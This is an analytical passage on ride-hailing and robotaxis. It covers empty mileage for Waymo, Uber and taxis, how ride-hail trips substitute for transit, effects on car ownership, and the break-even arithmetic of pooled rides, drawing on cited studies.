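Empty driving predates ride-hailing. In *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business*, Cramer and Krueger (2016) compared conventional taxis with UberX, Uber's standard service, in a few American cities. Taxis had a passenger for 39 to 41 per cent of their miles. Henao and colleagues report that the UberX figure was 55 per cent in Seattle and 64 per cent in Los Angeles. For every 100 miles with a passenger, taxis drove about 150 empty miles and UberX drove between 56 and 81.

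The advantage is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Uber's records began when a driver opened the app, so they left out commuting and understated empty driving. They may also have overstated it by counting some cars as empty while they were carrying Lyft passengers. Uber drivers have the advantage because they can park and wait for a request, while taxi drivers who rely on street hails have to keep moving to find passengers.

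A ride-hail trip that replaces a taxi trip of the same length therefore usually reduces traffic. But this comparison is a poor guide to the effect of the much larger ride-hail industry, because most of its passengers were not taking taxis before.

### Waymo's first thousand days

Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, added up the monthly mileage in Waymo's California filings from August 2023 to December 2025. In that time the cars drove 86.3 million miles and completed 13.8 million trips. They had no passenger for 46.4 per cent of the distance, even though Waymo has no drivers who commute, work for a competitor or ignore instructions.

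The share was only 36 per cent in the first month. It rose as the service grew, then settled between 55 and 57 per cent from mid-2025. Pickup driving slowly fell as a share of the miles, which Abdelhalim attributes to a larger fleet spread more evenly among more riders. The wait between trips also shortened, to about 18 minutes by the end of 2025. But Period 1 driving rose and fell without a trend.

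Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles the state filings, has monthly totals up to June 2026. They put Waymo's progress in a different light:

| Month | Period 1, share of miles | Period 2, share of miles | With a passenger | Empty miles per trip | Passenger miles per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 32% | 20% | 48% | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| December 2024 | 38% | 13% | 49% | 3.1 | 3.0 |
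| December 2025 | 31% | 12% | 57% | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| June 2026 | 26% | 15% | 58% | 2.8 | 3.9 |

Abdelhalim reports that Waymo's empty driving fell from 5.1 miles per trip in August 2023 to about 2.8 at the end of 2025. Nearly all of that fall came in the first four months, and the figure has barely changed since, while the number of trips has grown more than seventeenfold. The share of miles driven with a passenger rose because trips got longer as Waymo expanded into the suburbs and began using freeways.

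That is still some improvement, since the cars now drive fewer empty miles for each mile of service. Holding empty driving steady while expanding into less dense areas also took effort. But it isn't what one would expect if a bigger fleet and better software were steadily eliminating empty trips.

Waymo's cars had no passenger for 43.1 per cent of their miles in the first quarter of 2026 and 41.1 per cent in the second, although redactions in some filings make the 2026 totals incomplete. Hubbard puts the empty share for the third quarter at "nearly half", so the improvement may not have continued.

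Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, shows how inefficient a very small fleet can be. In January 2026 it gave about 5,500 rides in California, and its cars drove 75 per cent of their miles empty, according to Platform Aeronaut. By June it was giving 13,400 rides a month and the share had fallen to 57 per cent. Unlike Waymo's recent gains, this improvement included a drop in empty driving per trip, from 4.9 miles to 3.2.

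### The argument over New York

*How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, a July 2026 report by a research programme at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans, concluded that replacing the city's Ubers and Lyfts with robotaxis would increase driving. Open Plans' summary, *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, compares 71 empty miles per 100 passenger miles for Waymo in California with 49 for New York's ride-hailing cars. This means that 42 per cent of Waymo's miles are empty, against 33 per cent for the New York cars. At those rates, a robotaxi would drive about 15 per cent further in total to carry passengers the same distance.

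Scarce parking could increase empty mileage in Manhattan. Waymo's cars are parked for an estimated 58 per cent of their waiting time in California, where spaces are much easier to find. Open Plans estimates that if the cars could park for only 33 per cent of that time, their empty mileage would rise by 37 per cent.

Cars that park for 58 per cent of the time are moving for the other 42 per cent. If the moving share rises to 67 per cent, Period 1 driving goes up by about 60 per cent, and Period 1 makes up nearly two-thirds of Waymo's empty miles. The estimate assumes that a car with nowhere to park keeps driving at the usual speed, but the operator could choose otherwise, for instance by sending it to a garage.

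In a reply published by Streetsblog NYC, which shares a parent company with Open Plans, Waymo spokesman Ethan Teicher said that the company's empty driving in California was "decreasing over time as we increase the efficiency and utilization of our fleet". He also objected to the idea that Waymo would replace New York's whole fleet, because the company had about 3,500 cars nationwide and the city had more than 100,000 for-hire drivers. He agreed that parking was a problem and argued that Waymo has a strong reason to cut empty miles because it owns its cars.

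The first claim holds for the share of miles since 2023, but not for empty miles per trip since the end of 2023. The objection about scale is fair for the next few years, but it doesn't refute the comparison, which is about how far each car drives for each passenger.

I think the comparison has a different weakness, though, because it ignores differences between California and New York and between a robotaxi's working day and a driver's. New York's 49 miles exclude drivers' commutes. In Denver, the drive home alone added 27 miles per 100 passenger miles, and adding that many to New York's figure would more than close the gap of 22. Some of the gap may remain, since New York's full-time drivers probably commute less per passenger than the Denver driver, a student working short shifts.

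### Why the figures differ

The table shows what each measurement includes. None of the human-driven figures covers the whole of a driver's day.

| Measurement | Share empty | Commuting | Pickup driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver, 2016: Henao and colleagues | 40.8% of distance | Drive home only | Counted as empty |
| San Francisco, 2016: San Francisco County Transportation Authority | 20.3% of distance | Left out | Counted as passenger driving |
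| UberX in Seattle and Los Angeles: Cramer and Krueger | 36 to 45% of distance | Left out | Counted as empty |
| Manhattan core, 2018: New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission and Department of Transportation | 41% of time | Left out | Counted as empty |
| Toronto, 2025: Young and colleagues | About a third of distance, 48% of time | Left out | Counted as empty |
| Waymo in California, 2023 to 2025: Abdelhalim | 46.4% of distance | No driver to commute | Counted as empty |

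The share of empty driving depends heavily on trip length as well as on definitions. A car that drives three empty miles for each ride is empty for 43 per cent of the distance if the rides average four miles, but only 27 per cent if they average eight. A fleet that serves the suburbs and the airport can therefore have a lower share than one that makes short trips downtown, even if it does just as much empty driving per ride.

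Drivers travel less without a passenger where requests and cars are close together, because pickups are short and the next passenger is rarely far away. But the densest districts also have the least parking, so drivers there spend more of their waiting time driving around or double-parked.

### Why software hasn't ended it

Software can choose the best available car, but it can't even out demand when most people are travelling in the same direction, and short pickups still depend on having spare cars nearby. In the New York agencies' model, cutting the share of time that cars spend empty in the Manhattan core from 41 to 31 per cent would make riders there wait 11 per cent longer in the evening peak. That is a modest increase in exchange for fewer cars on the street, but a company competing on speed would rather avoid it.

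The agencies argue that Uber, Lyft and their competitors oversupplied the market with cars to keep waits short and attract more riders. This cost the companies little when drivers paid for the empty time. Waymo pays for its own idle cars, so Teicher's point about ownership is a good one. However, Waymo is also trying to win customers in new areas, which requires having cars there before there are enough riders to keep them busy.

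A human driver who uses both Uber and Lyft can pick up whichever company's customer is closer. The Denver researcher, for example, sometimes received a request from one app before he had finished parking after a ride with the other. A robotaxi that serves a single app may also have to drive past another company's customers to reach its own. Complete control over each car doesn't prevent this, and in a city with several separate robotaxi fleets, each would have the same problem.

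## Do riders come from public transit or from their own cars?

Riders come from both. In surveys, between a fifth and two-fifths of ride-hail passengers say they would otherwise have taken public transit, and roughly half say they would have gone by car or taxi. The net effect on transit ridership is harder to establish, because ride-hailing also makes it easier to live without a car, and people without cars use transit more.

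### What passengers say they gave up

Researchers use the term "mode substitution" for replacing one way of travelling with another. The simplest way to measure it is to ask passengers what they would have done without the app. The Denver researcher who recorded his own mileage as a driver also asked his passengers this, and 34 per cent of the 311 who answered said they would have taken transit, walked or cycled. *Substitution or Complement?* (Jin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) puts the share for transit alone at 22 per cent. Only 1 per cent were using the ride to get to or from transit.

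Jin and colleagues list similar results from elsewhere. In San Francisco, 33 per cent of ride-hailing trips replaced transit. In Santiago, Chile, 38 per cent did, and 3 per cent of passengers were connecting with a bus or train.

In Clewlow and Mishra's 2017 survey of seven large American cities, 49 to 61 per cent of ride-hailing trips replaced transit, walking or cycling, or would not have happened at all. The 2019 study of San Francisco traffic by Erhardt, Roy and their co-authors gives a range of 43 to 61 per cent across several surveys. That range measures extra car travel. It overstates the loss to transit because it includes people who would have walked or stayed at home.

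California has more detailed data. *Barriers to Reducing the Carbon Footprint of Transportation Part 1* (Giller, Compostella and colleagues, 2024) uses week-long travel diaries from 2018 and 2019, covering 8,748 ride-hail trips in four metropolitan regions. A phone app tracked each person by GPS and asked about individual trips. In the part of the sample used to study substitution, transit was the most common alternative, at 30 per cent. More than half of the trips replaced transit, walking, cycling or a shared car journey, or created new driving.

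Without ride-hailing, most riders would have used their usual mode of transport, with drivers driving and transit users taking transit. Transit users were also the most likely to hail a ride. Giller, Young and Circella (2024), in *Correlates of Modal Substitution and Induced Travel of Ridehailing in California*, found that people without a car were more likely to be replacing a transit trip and among the least likely to say they would have cancelled the journey. So the riders who switch from transit are often people without a car who have to make the trip anyway.

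### What the surveys can't show

Passengers can only guess how they would have travelled without ride-hailing, though they usually know whether they have a car at home. A bigger problem is that the percentages are shares of ride-hail trips, so they don't by themselves show how much ridership transit loses. Suppose a city's buses and trains would otherwise carry 500,000 trips a day. If there are 100,000 ride-hail trips a day and 30 per cent of them would have been made by transit, transit loses 6 per cent of its trips. If there are only 10,000 ride-hail trips, the same 30 per cent share means a loss of 0.6 per cent.

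The surveys also reach only people who are using ride-hailing. They miss commuters who take the train every day because ride-hailing could get them home in an emergency, but who rarely need it.

Most of these answers also predate the pandemic. *The Long-term Impacts of the Pandemic on Ridehailing Use* (Loa, Circella and Lee, 2026) compares surveys of Californians from 2019 and 2023. Commuting by ride-hail had become more common, while pooled rides had nearly disappeared: 47 per cent of the 2023 respondents had never taken one, and another 46 per cent hadn't in the previous month. Pooled passengers had been especially likely to come from transit, so the share of riders who come from transit may have fallen since, though more commuting could raise it again.

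### Trips that transit could have carried

Trip records avoid the small samples and the guesswork, but the results depend on which trips researchers count as replaceable by transit. Jin and colleagues used route-planning software to find the best transit alternative to each of 16.9 million ride-hail trips made in Shanghai in September 2022. They counted a trip as replaceable if transit was much cheaper, required little walking and at most two transfers, and took no more than 15 extra minutes. About 9.1 per cent of trips qualified. The share ranged from 5 per cent under stricter limits to 22 per cent under looser ones.

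Another 9.2 per cent of trips connected with transit. Earlier researchers had usually counted any trip that began or ended close to a station as a connection, including trips to nearby shops. Jin and colleagues counted only trips where the passenger had entered the station itself as the pickup or destination. These trips were most common in the suburbs, while replaceable trips were concentrated in the centre.

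An earlier study of Shanghai, based on 2016 data, classed 15 to 38 per cent of trips as replaceable and 5 to 10 per cent as connections. Jin and colleagues conclude that ride-hailing competes less with transit now that the market has matured and the metro has grown. That is plausible, but the method also changed between the studies, and the results depend heavily on the method. In Chicago, one team classed 47 per cent of trips as replaceable. According to Cities Today's *Most Uber and Lyft trips replaceable by public transit, says study*, another team put the figure at 99 per cent, counting any trip that some combination of buses and trains could have completed.

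People who could have taken a bus would not necessarily have done so. One of the researchers behind the 99 per cent figure pointed out that walking to the stop and waiting take up about half the time of a transit trip. Similarly, connecting trips do not necessarily add metro passengers, because someone who takes a ride-hailing car to the station may previously have walked there or taken a bus.

### Did transit lose riders?

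Transit ridership counts include all passengers, whether or not they use ride-hailing. It is hard to separate the effect of ride-hailing from the effects of cheap petrol, rising incomes and everything else that changed in the same years.

Hall, Palsson and Price (2018), in *Is Uber a substitute or complement for public transit?*, used monthly figures from American transit agencies for 2004 to 2015. Uber had arrived in 196 metropolitan areas by then, at different dates. The team compared the change in ridership where Uber had arrived with the change over the same months where it hadn't, a method called difference-in-differences. In simplified form, their model is

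log(ridership) = β × (Uber present) + agency effect + month effect + local trend + controls

The agency effect accounts for lasting differences between places such as New York and a small town, and the month effect accounts for national ups and downs. The local trend lets ridership in each area grow or shrink at its own steady rate. The controls include fares, the amount of service, petrol prices and employment. After these adjustments, β is roughly the percentage change in ridership associated with Uber's presence.

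This method works only if Uber didn't choose cities because of what was happening to their transit. Uber executives told the team that transit played no part in its choice of cities, and the company did enter areas largely in order of population.

Averaged over all the months after Uber arrived, its estimated effect on transit ridership was an increase of 0.3 per cent, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the effect grew with time, and after two years the typical transit agency had about 5 per cent more riders than it would have had without Uber. The team suggests that Uber covers trips that fixed timetables miss, such as a late trip home, while transit remains much cheaper for everyday travel.

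The "typical agency" is small, because the model gives equal weight to every agency and half of them carried fewer than 82,000 riders a month. When Hall and colleagues weighted the agencies by ridership, the effect on total American ridership was close to zero.

Bus ridership fell by 15 per cent between 2012 and 2018. In *Why has public transit ridership declined in the United States?*, Erhardt, Hoque and colleagues (2022) attribute a 10 per cent loss to ride-hailing, more than to any other cause. Using a model detailed in the National Academies' *Recent Decline in Public Transportation Ridership* (2022), they estimate that in the areas with the largest transit budgets, bus ridership fell by 1.9 per cent for every year after ride-hailing arrived. Elsewhere it fell by 3.4 per cent a year. Cheaper petrol reduced bus ridership by another 3 to 4 per cent.

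| Type of transit | Estimated effect of ride-hailing | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies with fewer riders | +6.0% | Hall and colleagues |
| Agencies with more riders | −2.1% | Hall and colleagues |
| Agencies in smaller metropolitan areas | −5.9% | Hall and colleagues |
| Agencies in larger metropolitan areas | +0.8% | Hall and colleagues |
| Buses, by size of the area's transit budget | −10% to −12% | National Academies |
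| Rail, largest transit budgets | +1.3%, not significant | National Academies |
| Rail, medium transit budgets | −9.7% | National Academies |

Although their headline findings differ, both teams found that transit lost riders in smaller metropolitan areas and that large rail systems held up well, perhaps because a long train journey is expensive to replace with a car. They disagree mainly about buses in big cities.

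Timing probably explains part of this. Hall and colleagues' data end in 2015, but bus ridership fell most steeply between 2014 and 2018, as ride-hailing was growing fast. The local trends in their analysis may also have absorbed some of a gradual decline. Hall has since warned that many studies of this kind can mislead when cities adopt a service at different times and its effects keep growing, and his own 2018 paper fits that description.

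The later model measures ride-hailing by the number of years since it arrived, so its estimate of ride-hailing's effect could include the effect of anything else that got steadily worse for buses over the same years. The researchers also tried more than 100 versions before settling on one. Still, the model reproduced the total fall in bus ridership to within one percentage point in two of the three groups of cities, and it made reasonable predictions for the decade before 2012.

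Other estimates are inconclusive. Diao and colleagues found an 8.9 per cent decline in American transit ridership, but the average across published estimates is near zero. Still, a fall in bus ridership by 2018 fits what passengers said in surveys and seems more likely than no fall. The 10 per cent figure is much less certain.

### Do lost fares lead to service cuts?

A transit agency that loses passengers also loses fare revenue. The National Academies report warns that agencies often respond by cutting service, which drives away more passengers and reduces revenue again. This cycle could turn a modest initial loss into lasting damage.

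The report's own estimates allow a rough calculation of how far this would go. Each 1 per cent change in bus service changes ridership by about 0.45 per cent. Suppose that fares cover 30 per cent of an agency's costs and that ride-hailing takes 10 per cent of its passengers. The agency loses 3 per cent of its budget and cuts service by 3 per cent, which costs it another 1.35 per cent of its passengers. That loss leads to a further cut of 0.4 per cent, and so on. If R is the total percentage change in ridership, then

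R = −10 + (0.45 × 0.30)R, and so R ≈ −11.6.

The spiral adds about 1.6 percentage points and then stops. It would be worse if the agency depended more on fares, or if councils and states cut subsidies because fewer people were riding.

Between 2012 and 2018, American transit agencies as a group increased bus service by 4 to 12 per cent and rail service by 12 to 23 per cent, depending on the group of cities. Buses still lost passengers, but they would have lost more without the extra service. In the areas with the smallest transit budgets, fares rose by 18 per cent after inflation, which reduced bus ridership there by about 4 per cent, but nobody has shown that ride-hailing caused the fare increase.

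Hall and colleagues provide one hint that ride-hailing could start a spiral of lost riders and service cuts. Their main model holds the amount of service constant, so its estimates exclude passengers lost through service cuts. When they removed all the controls, the gap between Uber's effects on large and small agencies widened from about 8 to about 15 percentage points. Service cuts at large agencies could explain this, but so could changes in population or jobs, since the controls for those were removed too. These studies therefore don't demonstrate a spiral, though one remains possible.

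### What happens when a station opens

In *Uber versus Trains?*, Gonzalez-Navarro, Wheeler and colleagues (2025) studied how new transit affects ride-hailing, using records of Uber trips around 650 new rail stations in 35 countries. For each station, they compared trips in rings at different distances, before and after it opened, with trips in a ring 1,100 to 1,200 metres away.

Uber trips rose by 48 per cent within 100 metres of a new station. These trips were short, and most of the increase came from people who neither lived nor worked nearby, which suggests they were riding to or from the train. Trips fell by about 2 per cent between 300 and 700 metres away. That band covers 40 times the area of the inner circle, so total Uber use around the stations hardly changed.

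The team then followed people who lived or worked within 500 metres. Their Uber trips near the station fell by 6 to 10 per cent, so some of them had evidently been using Uber because they lacked a good train service. Across the whole city, though, their Uber trips fell by only about 3 per cent. They seem to have made slightly more Uber trips elsewhere, but this is less certain because their travel already differed from the comparison group's before the opening.

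A likely reason is that people who take the train to work don't have a car with them during the day, so they hail a ride if they need to go somewhere. Each such ride could look like a loss to transit in a survey, even though the rider would otherwise have driven to work.

The study covers only six months after each opening, too short for many people to sell a car or move house. The calculation of Uber's effect on transit ridership is also unfinished in the December 2025 draft.

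### The household that sells its car

Hall gives a stronger version of the same argument, in which a woman sells her car because she can use ride-hailing for urgent trips, and usually takes the bus instead. On the rare days she hails a car, a survey would count a lost transit trip, because she would otherwise have taken the bus. But without ride-hailing she would have kept her car and driven all year, so transit has gained a regular passenger.

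As a hypothetical example, suppose one passenger used to drive 2,000 miles a year and now takes 50 ride-hail trips of four miles each instead. If a third of a ride-hailing car's distance is empty, her trips cause 300 miles of driving, a saving of 1,700. A second passenger, who never had a car, takes the same 50 trips instead of the bus and adds 300 miles. The first passenger's saving offsets the miles added by between five and six passengers like the second.

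More generally, let M be the distance a household drove each year before selling its car, and a the ride-hail driving each passenger causes in a year. If all the other passengers switched from the bus, total driving falls when the share of passengers who gave up a car exceeds a/M. This threshold is 15 per cent in the example. It would be 7.5 per cent if the car had covered 4,000 miles, and lower still if some of the other passengers would have driven anyway. Total driving can therefore fall even if only a substantial minority of passengers sell their cars.

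*Ridesourcing and vehicle ownership* (Bilgin, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025), a review of 34 studies, provides the best evidence on how common this is. Early surveys, including Clewlow and Mishra's, found that most ride-hail users kept their cars but drove them somewhat less.

Uber and Lyft stopped operating in Austin in 2016, which allowed a more direct test. In a survey of their former customers, 45 per cent had gone back to driving their own cars and 9 per cent had bought a car. This evidence is more convincing than answers to a hypothetical question because people were reporting what they had done. The 9 per cent figure suggests that ride-hailing had been taking the place of a car for about one customer in eleven, which is between the two thresholds above. But some of these buyers would have bought a car anyway, and other customers may have managed without one because smaller companies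 such as RideAustin were still running.

Vehicle registration data cover far more people, but the findings conflict. Bilgin and colleagues report that a 2019 study by Ward and colleagues found that vehicles per head fell by an average of 3 per cent in American states after ride-hailing arrived. In 2021, Ward and colleagues found an increase in urban areas. Vehicle numbers did not change significantly in Great Britain overall, although they fell in London. New registrations rose in China and Bangladesh.

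Cars bought by drivers are one reason the effect of ride-hailing on car ownership is unclear. The total number of cars can stay flat while many families give up a car, because other people buy cars to drive for Uber. The only study in the review that separated the two groups found that the number of private cars in India fell after ride-hailing arrived, while the number of commercial vehicles rose.

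Frequent ride-hail users own fewer cars than other people, but that could be why they use ride-hailing. *Exploring the influences of ride-hailing services on VMT and transit usage*, which used pre-pandemic data on California households, found that frequent users were more likely to take transit. People in households that used ride-hailing only one to three times a month drove more than people in other households. Both patterns fit Hall's example, but both could exist even if ride-hailing had changed nobody's habits. Finding out whether it did would require following the same households over time, and Bilgin and colleagues found no study that had done this.

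Car-free living may not have spread widely. In the cities that the National Academies report covers, the share of households without a car fell by 5 to 13 per cent from 2012 to 2018, while ride-hailing was expanding. Rising incomes and cheap petrol encouraged people to buy cars, so the fall might have been larger without ride-hailing. The figures also don't count households that went from two cars to one. But even if sales on the scale of Hall's example were common, they were too few to outweigh the purchases.

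### What robotaxi riders gave up

Robotaxi companies know where their passengers go but have published little about how they used to get there. Waymo (2024) told the San Francisco County Transportation Authority that 36 per cent of its San Francisco riders had used its cars to connect with other transit. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 1 per cent in Denver, which is a share of trips, because it counts every rider who had made such a connection at least once, even on only one of 50 Waymo trips.

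YipitData, a company that analyses consumer spending, looked at the emailed receipts of established Uber customers in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. It found 268 who began using Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025. Their Uber trips fell by 13.8 per cent, close to the 13.2 per cent fall among customers in the same places who never tried Waymo. The Waymo users' total ride-hail trips rose by 11 per cent.

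On these figures, Waymo took few trips from Uber, so most of the additional rides must have replaced something else or been new journeys. Receipts can't show whether riders would otherwise have taken a bus, driven their own car or stayed at home. The 268 riders were also unusually heavy Uber users, and some may have tried Waymo because they were already travelling more.

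## When does a ride-hail trip add to driving, and can shared rides prevent it?

Most ride-hail trips add to driving, even when they replace a trip in the passenger's own car, because the ride-hail car also drives some distance empty. Shared rides could reverse this if cars carried enough separate parties at once, but Uber and Lyft never came close to carrying enough in the American cities where researchers have calculated the effect.

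### The arithmetic

Suppose a fleet drives a share d of its miles with no passenger, and a share s of its passenger miles replaces driving. People travelling together count as one party, and a passenger mile means one mile travelled by one party. If each car carries one party at a time, a passenger mile takes 1/(1 − d) vehicle miles and removes s miles of other driving. It therefore adds

1/(1 − d) − s

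vehicle miles.

The Denver driver had no passenger for 40.8 per cent of his distance, so each passenger mile required 1.69 vehicle miles. Even if all his passengers would otherwise have driven (s = 1), each passenger mile added 0.69 miles of driving. If only 40 per cent of passenger miles replaced driving, each passenger mile added 1.29 miles. Waymo's cars in California drove 41.1 per cent of their miles empty in the second quarter of 2026, so their figures would be nearly the same.

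Better dispatching could remove at most 0.69 of the 1.29 miles, the part driven empty. The other 0.60 comes from carrying people who would otherwise have taken the bus, walked or stayed at home.

Avoiding a search for parking or selling a car can raise s above the share that surveys suggest. In the restaurant example, avoiding the half-mile search for parking makes s 1.125 and cuts the added driving from 0.69 to 0.56. Selling a car has a much bigger effect. The hypothetical passenger who replaced 2,000 miles of driving a year with 200 miles of rides has an s of 10.

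### How many parties must share a car?

With pooling, each mile that a car drives with passengers moves several parties forward at once. If it carries n parties on average, a passenger mile takes only 1/(n(1 − d)) vehicle miles. Total driving stays the same when this equals s, so the break-even number is

n = 1/(s(1 − d)).

For the Denver driver, that means 1.69 parties if everyone would otherwise have driven. If 40 per cent of the miles replaced driving, it means 4.2 parties, which is more than the four passenger seats in an ordinary car can hold.

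The average number of parties covers the whole distance driven with a passenger aboard, including the stretch before the second party gets in. Each party's trip counts as the length of its direct route, so detours lower the average. The table gives the miles of driving that each solo passenger mile adds, followed by the break-even number of parties.

| Share of fleet miles driven empty | All passenger miles replace driving | 70% replace driving | 40% replace driving |
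|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 miles; 1.3 parties | 0.55 miles; 1.8 parties | 0.85 miles; 3.1 parties |
| 33%, as in Toronto | 0.50 miles; 1.5 parties | 0.80 miles; 2.1 parties | 1.10 miles; 3.8 parties |
| 41%, as in Denver | 0.69 miles; 1.7 parties | 0.99 miles; 2.4 parties | 1.29 miles; 4.2 parties |

### The simulations behind the promise

The MIT work that encouraged hopes for pooling used taxi trips within Manhattan in 2011. Santi and colleagues represented these as a "shareability network", in which each trip is a point and a line joins two trips if one taxi could serve both without making either passenger more than a set number of minutes late. An algorithm then pairs trips to save the most travel time, using each trip at most once.

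In one version of the simulation, all requests were available in advance, and sharing saved 40 per cent of total travel time if passengers accepted delays of up to five minutes. A more realistic version, which could pair only trips that started within a minute of each other, saved 32 per cent. The delay passengers would accept mattered a great deal in this version. When it was only one minute, fewer than 30 per cent of trips could be shared, compared with 94.5 per cent when all requests were available in advance.

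These savings apply only to driving with passengers. Santi and colleagues estimated that taxis carried passengers for about 75 per cent of their working time, which reduces the savings to 30 and 24 per cent when empty trips are included.

The 40 and 32 per cent savings correspond to about 1.67 and 1.47 parties per car. The simulation compared shared taxis with unshared ones, and by that standard any successful match reduces driving. More sharing is needed to reduce driving compared with how people would travel without taxis. With taxis empty for only a quarter of the distance, avoiding extra driving would take 1.33 parties per car if every passenger would otherwise have driven, and 3.3 if 40 per cent would have.

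*On-demand high-capacity ride-sharing via dynamic trip-vehicle assignment* (Samaranayake, Alonso Mora and colleagues, 2017) describes software for shared vehicles that carry up to ten passengers and can change route as new requests arrive. The software works out which requests each vehicle could combine, makes a quick first assignment, and improves it for as long as time allows. It also sends idle vehicles to busy areas. The researchers tested it on about 3 million New York taxi rides.

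MIT News' *How ride-sharing can improve traffic, save money, and help the environment* describes a simulation in which 3,000 four-passenger cars served 98 per cent of New York's taxi demand with an average wait of 2.7 minutes. The city had nearly 14,000 taxis. According to the article, carpooling through apps could cut the number of vehicles on the road by a factor of three.

Mileage would not fall by the same factor. Santi and colleagues counted about 400,000 taxi trips on a typical day, so each of the 3,000 cars would have to serve about 130 a day.

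Both simulations also held demand fixed. The economist Joe Cortright objected to this in a post that Streetsblog Los Angeles' *No, Giant Shared Ubers Aren’t About to Solve City Traffic Problems* quotes. Taxis handled about 360,000 rides a day in Manhattan, while 2.8 million people travelled to or from the borough by public transit. A cheap shared taxi would appeal to some of those transit riders.

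Pooling would stop reducing driving if even a small share of transit travellers switched to it. If pooling saves 40 per cent of the driving for 360,000 taxi trips, it saves the equivalent of 144,000 solo trips. If each passenger who switches from the subway adds 60 per cent of a solo trip, 240,000 switchers would cancel that saving. That is fewer than 9 per cent of the transit travellers, assuming trips of similar length. Santi and colleagues even hoped that pooling would attract more passengers, to be served by the same number of taxis or more.

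The simulations assumed that passengers would share whenever the software found a suitable match, and that one dispatcher could see every request. Having a single dispatcher may matter little in New York. When Santi and colleagues removed three-quarters of the trips, nearly as large a share of the remaining trips could still be paired, at least when requests were known in advance. A smaller city with several competing companies would lose more matches.

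### What happened with real passengers

Bruce Schaller, a transport consultant, used Uber and Lyft's actual experience from 2014 to 2020. Schaller (2021), in *Can Sharing a Ride Make for Less Traffic?*, combined pooling rates, empty miles and passengers' previous ways of travelling. He found that ride-hail trips involved far more driving than the trips they replaced:

| Area | Increase in driving |
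|---|---|
| Chicago | 97% |
| New York | 114% |
| San Francisco | 118% |
| California suburbs | 118% |
| Boston | 157% |

These percentages apply only to trips made by ride-hail, so they don't mean that traffic in Boston more than doubled. They already include the effect of pooling. Schaller also looked at links to transit and at reduced cruising for parking, and found that neither made much difference.

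He then asked what it would take for ride-hailing to cause no increase at all. Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2021) gives his five conditions, all of which would have to hold at once:

| | Needed for no increase | Before the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Trips pooled | 85% | One-eighth to one-third, depending on the city |
| Other parties on most pooled trips | At least two | Usually one |
| Passengers who would have used a car or taxi | 70% | Half or less |
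| Share of mileage driven empty | 20% or less | 35 to 49% |
| Share of pooled passenger miles with nobody else sharing | 20% | 48% |

With s at 0.7 and d at 0.2, the break-even formula requires cars to carry 1.79 parties on average. Schaller's pooling conditions give almost the same figure, about 1.8, if nearly every shared mile has three parties aboard.

The figures in the pre-pandemic column give an average of 1.03 to 1.1 parties per car, assuming that pooled trips were as long as solo ones. A third of trips might be pooled, but two parties rode together for only about half the distance, so pooling removed at most about 9 per cent of the driving with passengers. It therefore did little to reduce traffic, even in the cities where people used it most.

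### Why the formula gives higher numbers

The formula also gives added driving as a percentage. Ride-hail driving divided by the driving it replaces is 1/(ns(1 − d)). If half of passenger miles replace driving, 35 per cent of fleet miles are empty and there are 1.1 parties per car, the ratio is 2.8, an increase of 180 per cent. Even with these inputs, the most favourable of the pre-pandemic values, the increase is larger than any of Schaller's.

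Taxis could explain most of the difference. The simple formula assumes that each replaced passenger mile avoids one vehicle mile, but conventional taxis drove about 2.5 miles for each mile with a passenger. If 35 per cent of passenger miles would otherwise have been in private cars and 15 per cent in taxis, each passenger mile avoids 0.35 + (0.15 × 2.5) = 0.73 vehicle miles, and the increase falls to just under 95 per cent, close to the Chicago figure. Those shares are only illustrative, but the result is sensitive to the number of former taxi passengers.

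The Denver researchers estimated that carrying their driver's passengers increased driving by about 83 per cent. With 40.8 per cent of the distance driven empty, this means each passenger mile replaced an average of 0.92 miles of driving, even though a third of the passengers said they would have taken transit, walked or cycled. Lifts from friends and taxi rides may help to explain this. Somebody who drives a friend to the airport and then goes home drives two miles for each mile of the friend's trip. If 30 per cent of the passenger miles replaced the passenger's own driving, 18 per cent replaced such lifts and 10 per cent replaced taxi rides, each passenger mile would replace 0.91 miles of driving. Long trips may also be more likely to replace driving, which matters because s depends on miles, while surveys usually count trips.

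The same difference appears in the older figure that Ratti and Rossant cited, 2.6 ride-hail miles for each mile of personal driving removed. It comes from Schaller Consulting's *The New Automobility* (2018) and covers all Uber and Lyft services, solo and shared. The report based its estimates on 37 per cent empty mileage and on 40 per cent of passengers switching from their own cars or taxis. With those inputs, and without pooling or any allowance for taxis' empty miles, the formula gives 4.0.

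Schaller Consulting also considered suburbs where 90 per cent of passengers would otherwise have used their own cars and 10 per cent of trips were pooled. The formula still gives an increase in driving of more than 70 per cent. The percentages vary a good deal with the treatment of taxis and lifts, but with this much empty mileage and so little pooling, driving increases in every version.

### Why pooling stayed rare

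Carpooling was declining in the United States long before Uber existed. Transfers Magazine's *How Lyft and Uber Can Fix — Not Cause — Congestion* reports that it fell from about 20 per cent of commutes in the 1970s to less than 10 per cent, despite billions of dollars spent on carpool lanes. The article suggested that apps could reverse the decline by making sharing easy. That looked possible for a while, as Lyft said in 2015 that half of its San Francisco trips were carpools.

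An app makes it easier to find a stranger going the same way, but the passenger still has to wait longer, accept detours and share the back seat. Schaller found that most people who switched from their own cars chose to ride alone. Pooled services mainly attracted people from transit, walking and cycling, who were used to slower journeys and presumably cared more about the fare.

A pooled ride could add more driving than a solo one. If a pooled trip has the Denver driver's share of empty miles, and each of two parties shares the car for 52 per cent of its journey, each passenger mile takes 1.25 vehicle miles. If only 20 per cent of such trips replace driving, each passenger mile adds an average of 1.05 vehicle miles, compared with 0.69 for a solo passenger who would otherwise have driven. Cutting the fare to attract more sharers could put more passengers in each car but also lower the share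 of trips that replace driving.

Pooling could also lose the company money. If a solo ride costs $15 and a shared ride $10, two passengers pay $20 if they share and $30 if they ride alone. Sharing saves a car trip, but with human drivers much of that saving is in drivers' time, which the company may not be paying for. If no second passenger turns up, the company has sold a solo ride at a discount. In *Development dilemma of ride-sharing*, Chen, Huang and Ke (2024) ran simulations using travel data from nine cities and estimates of how customers respond to prices and detours. They found that pooling could benefit society while reducing revenue for the company or its drivers, which weakens the company's reason to offer it.

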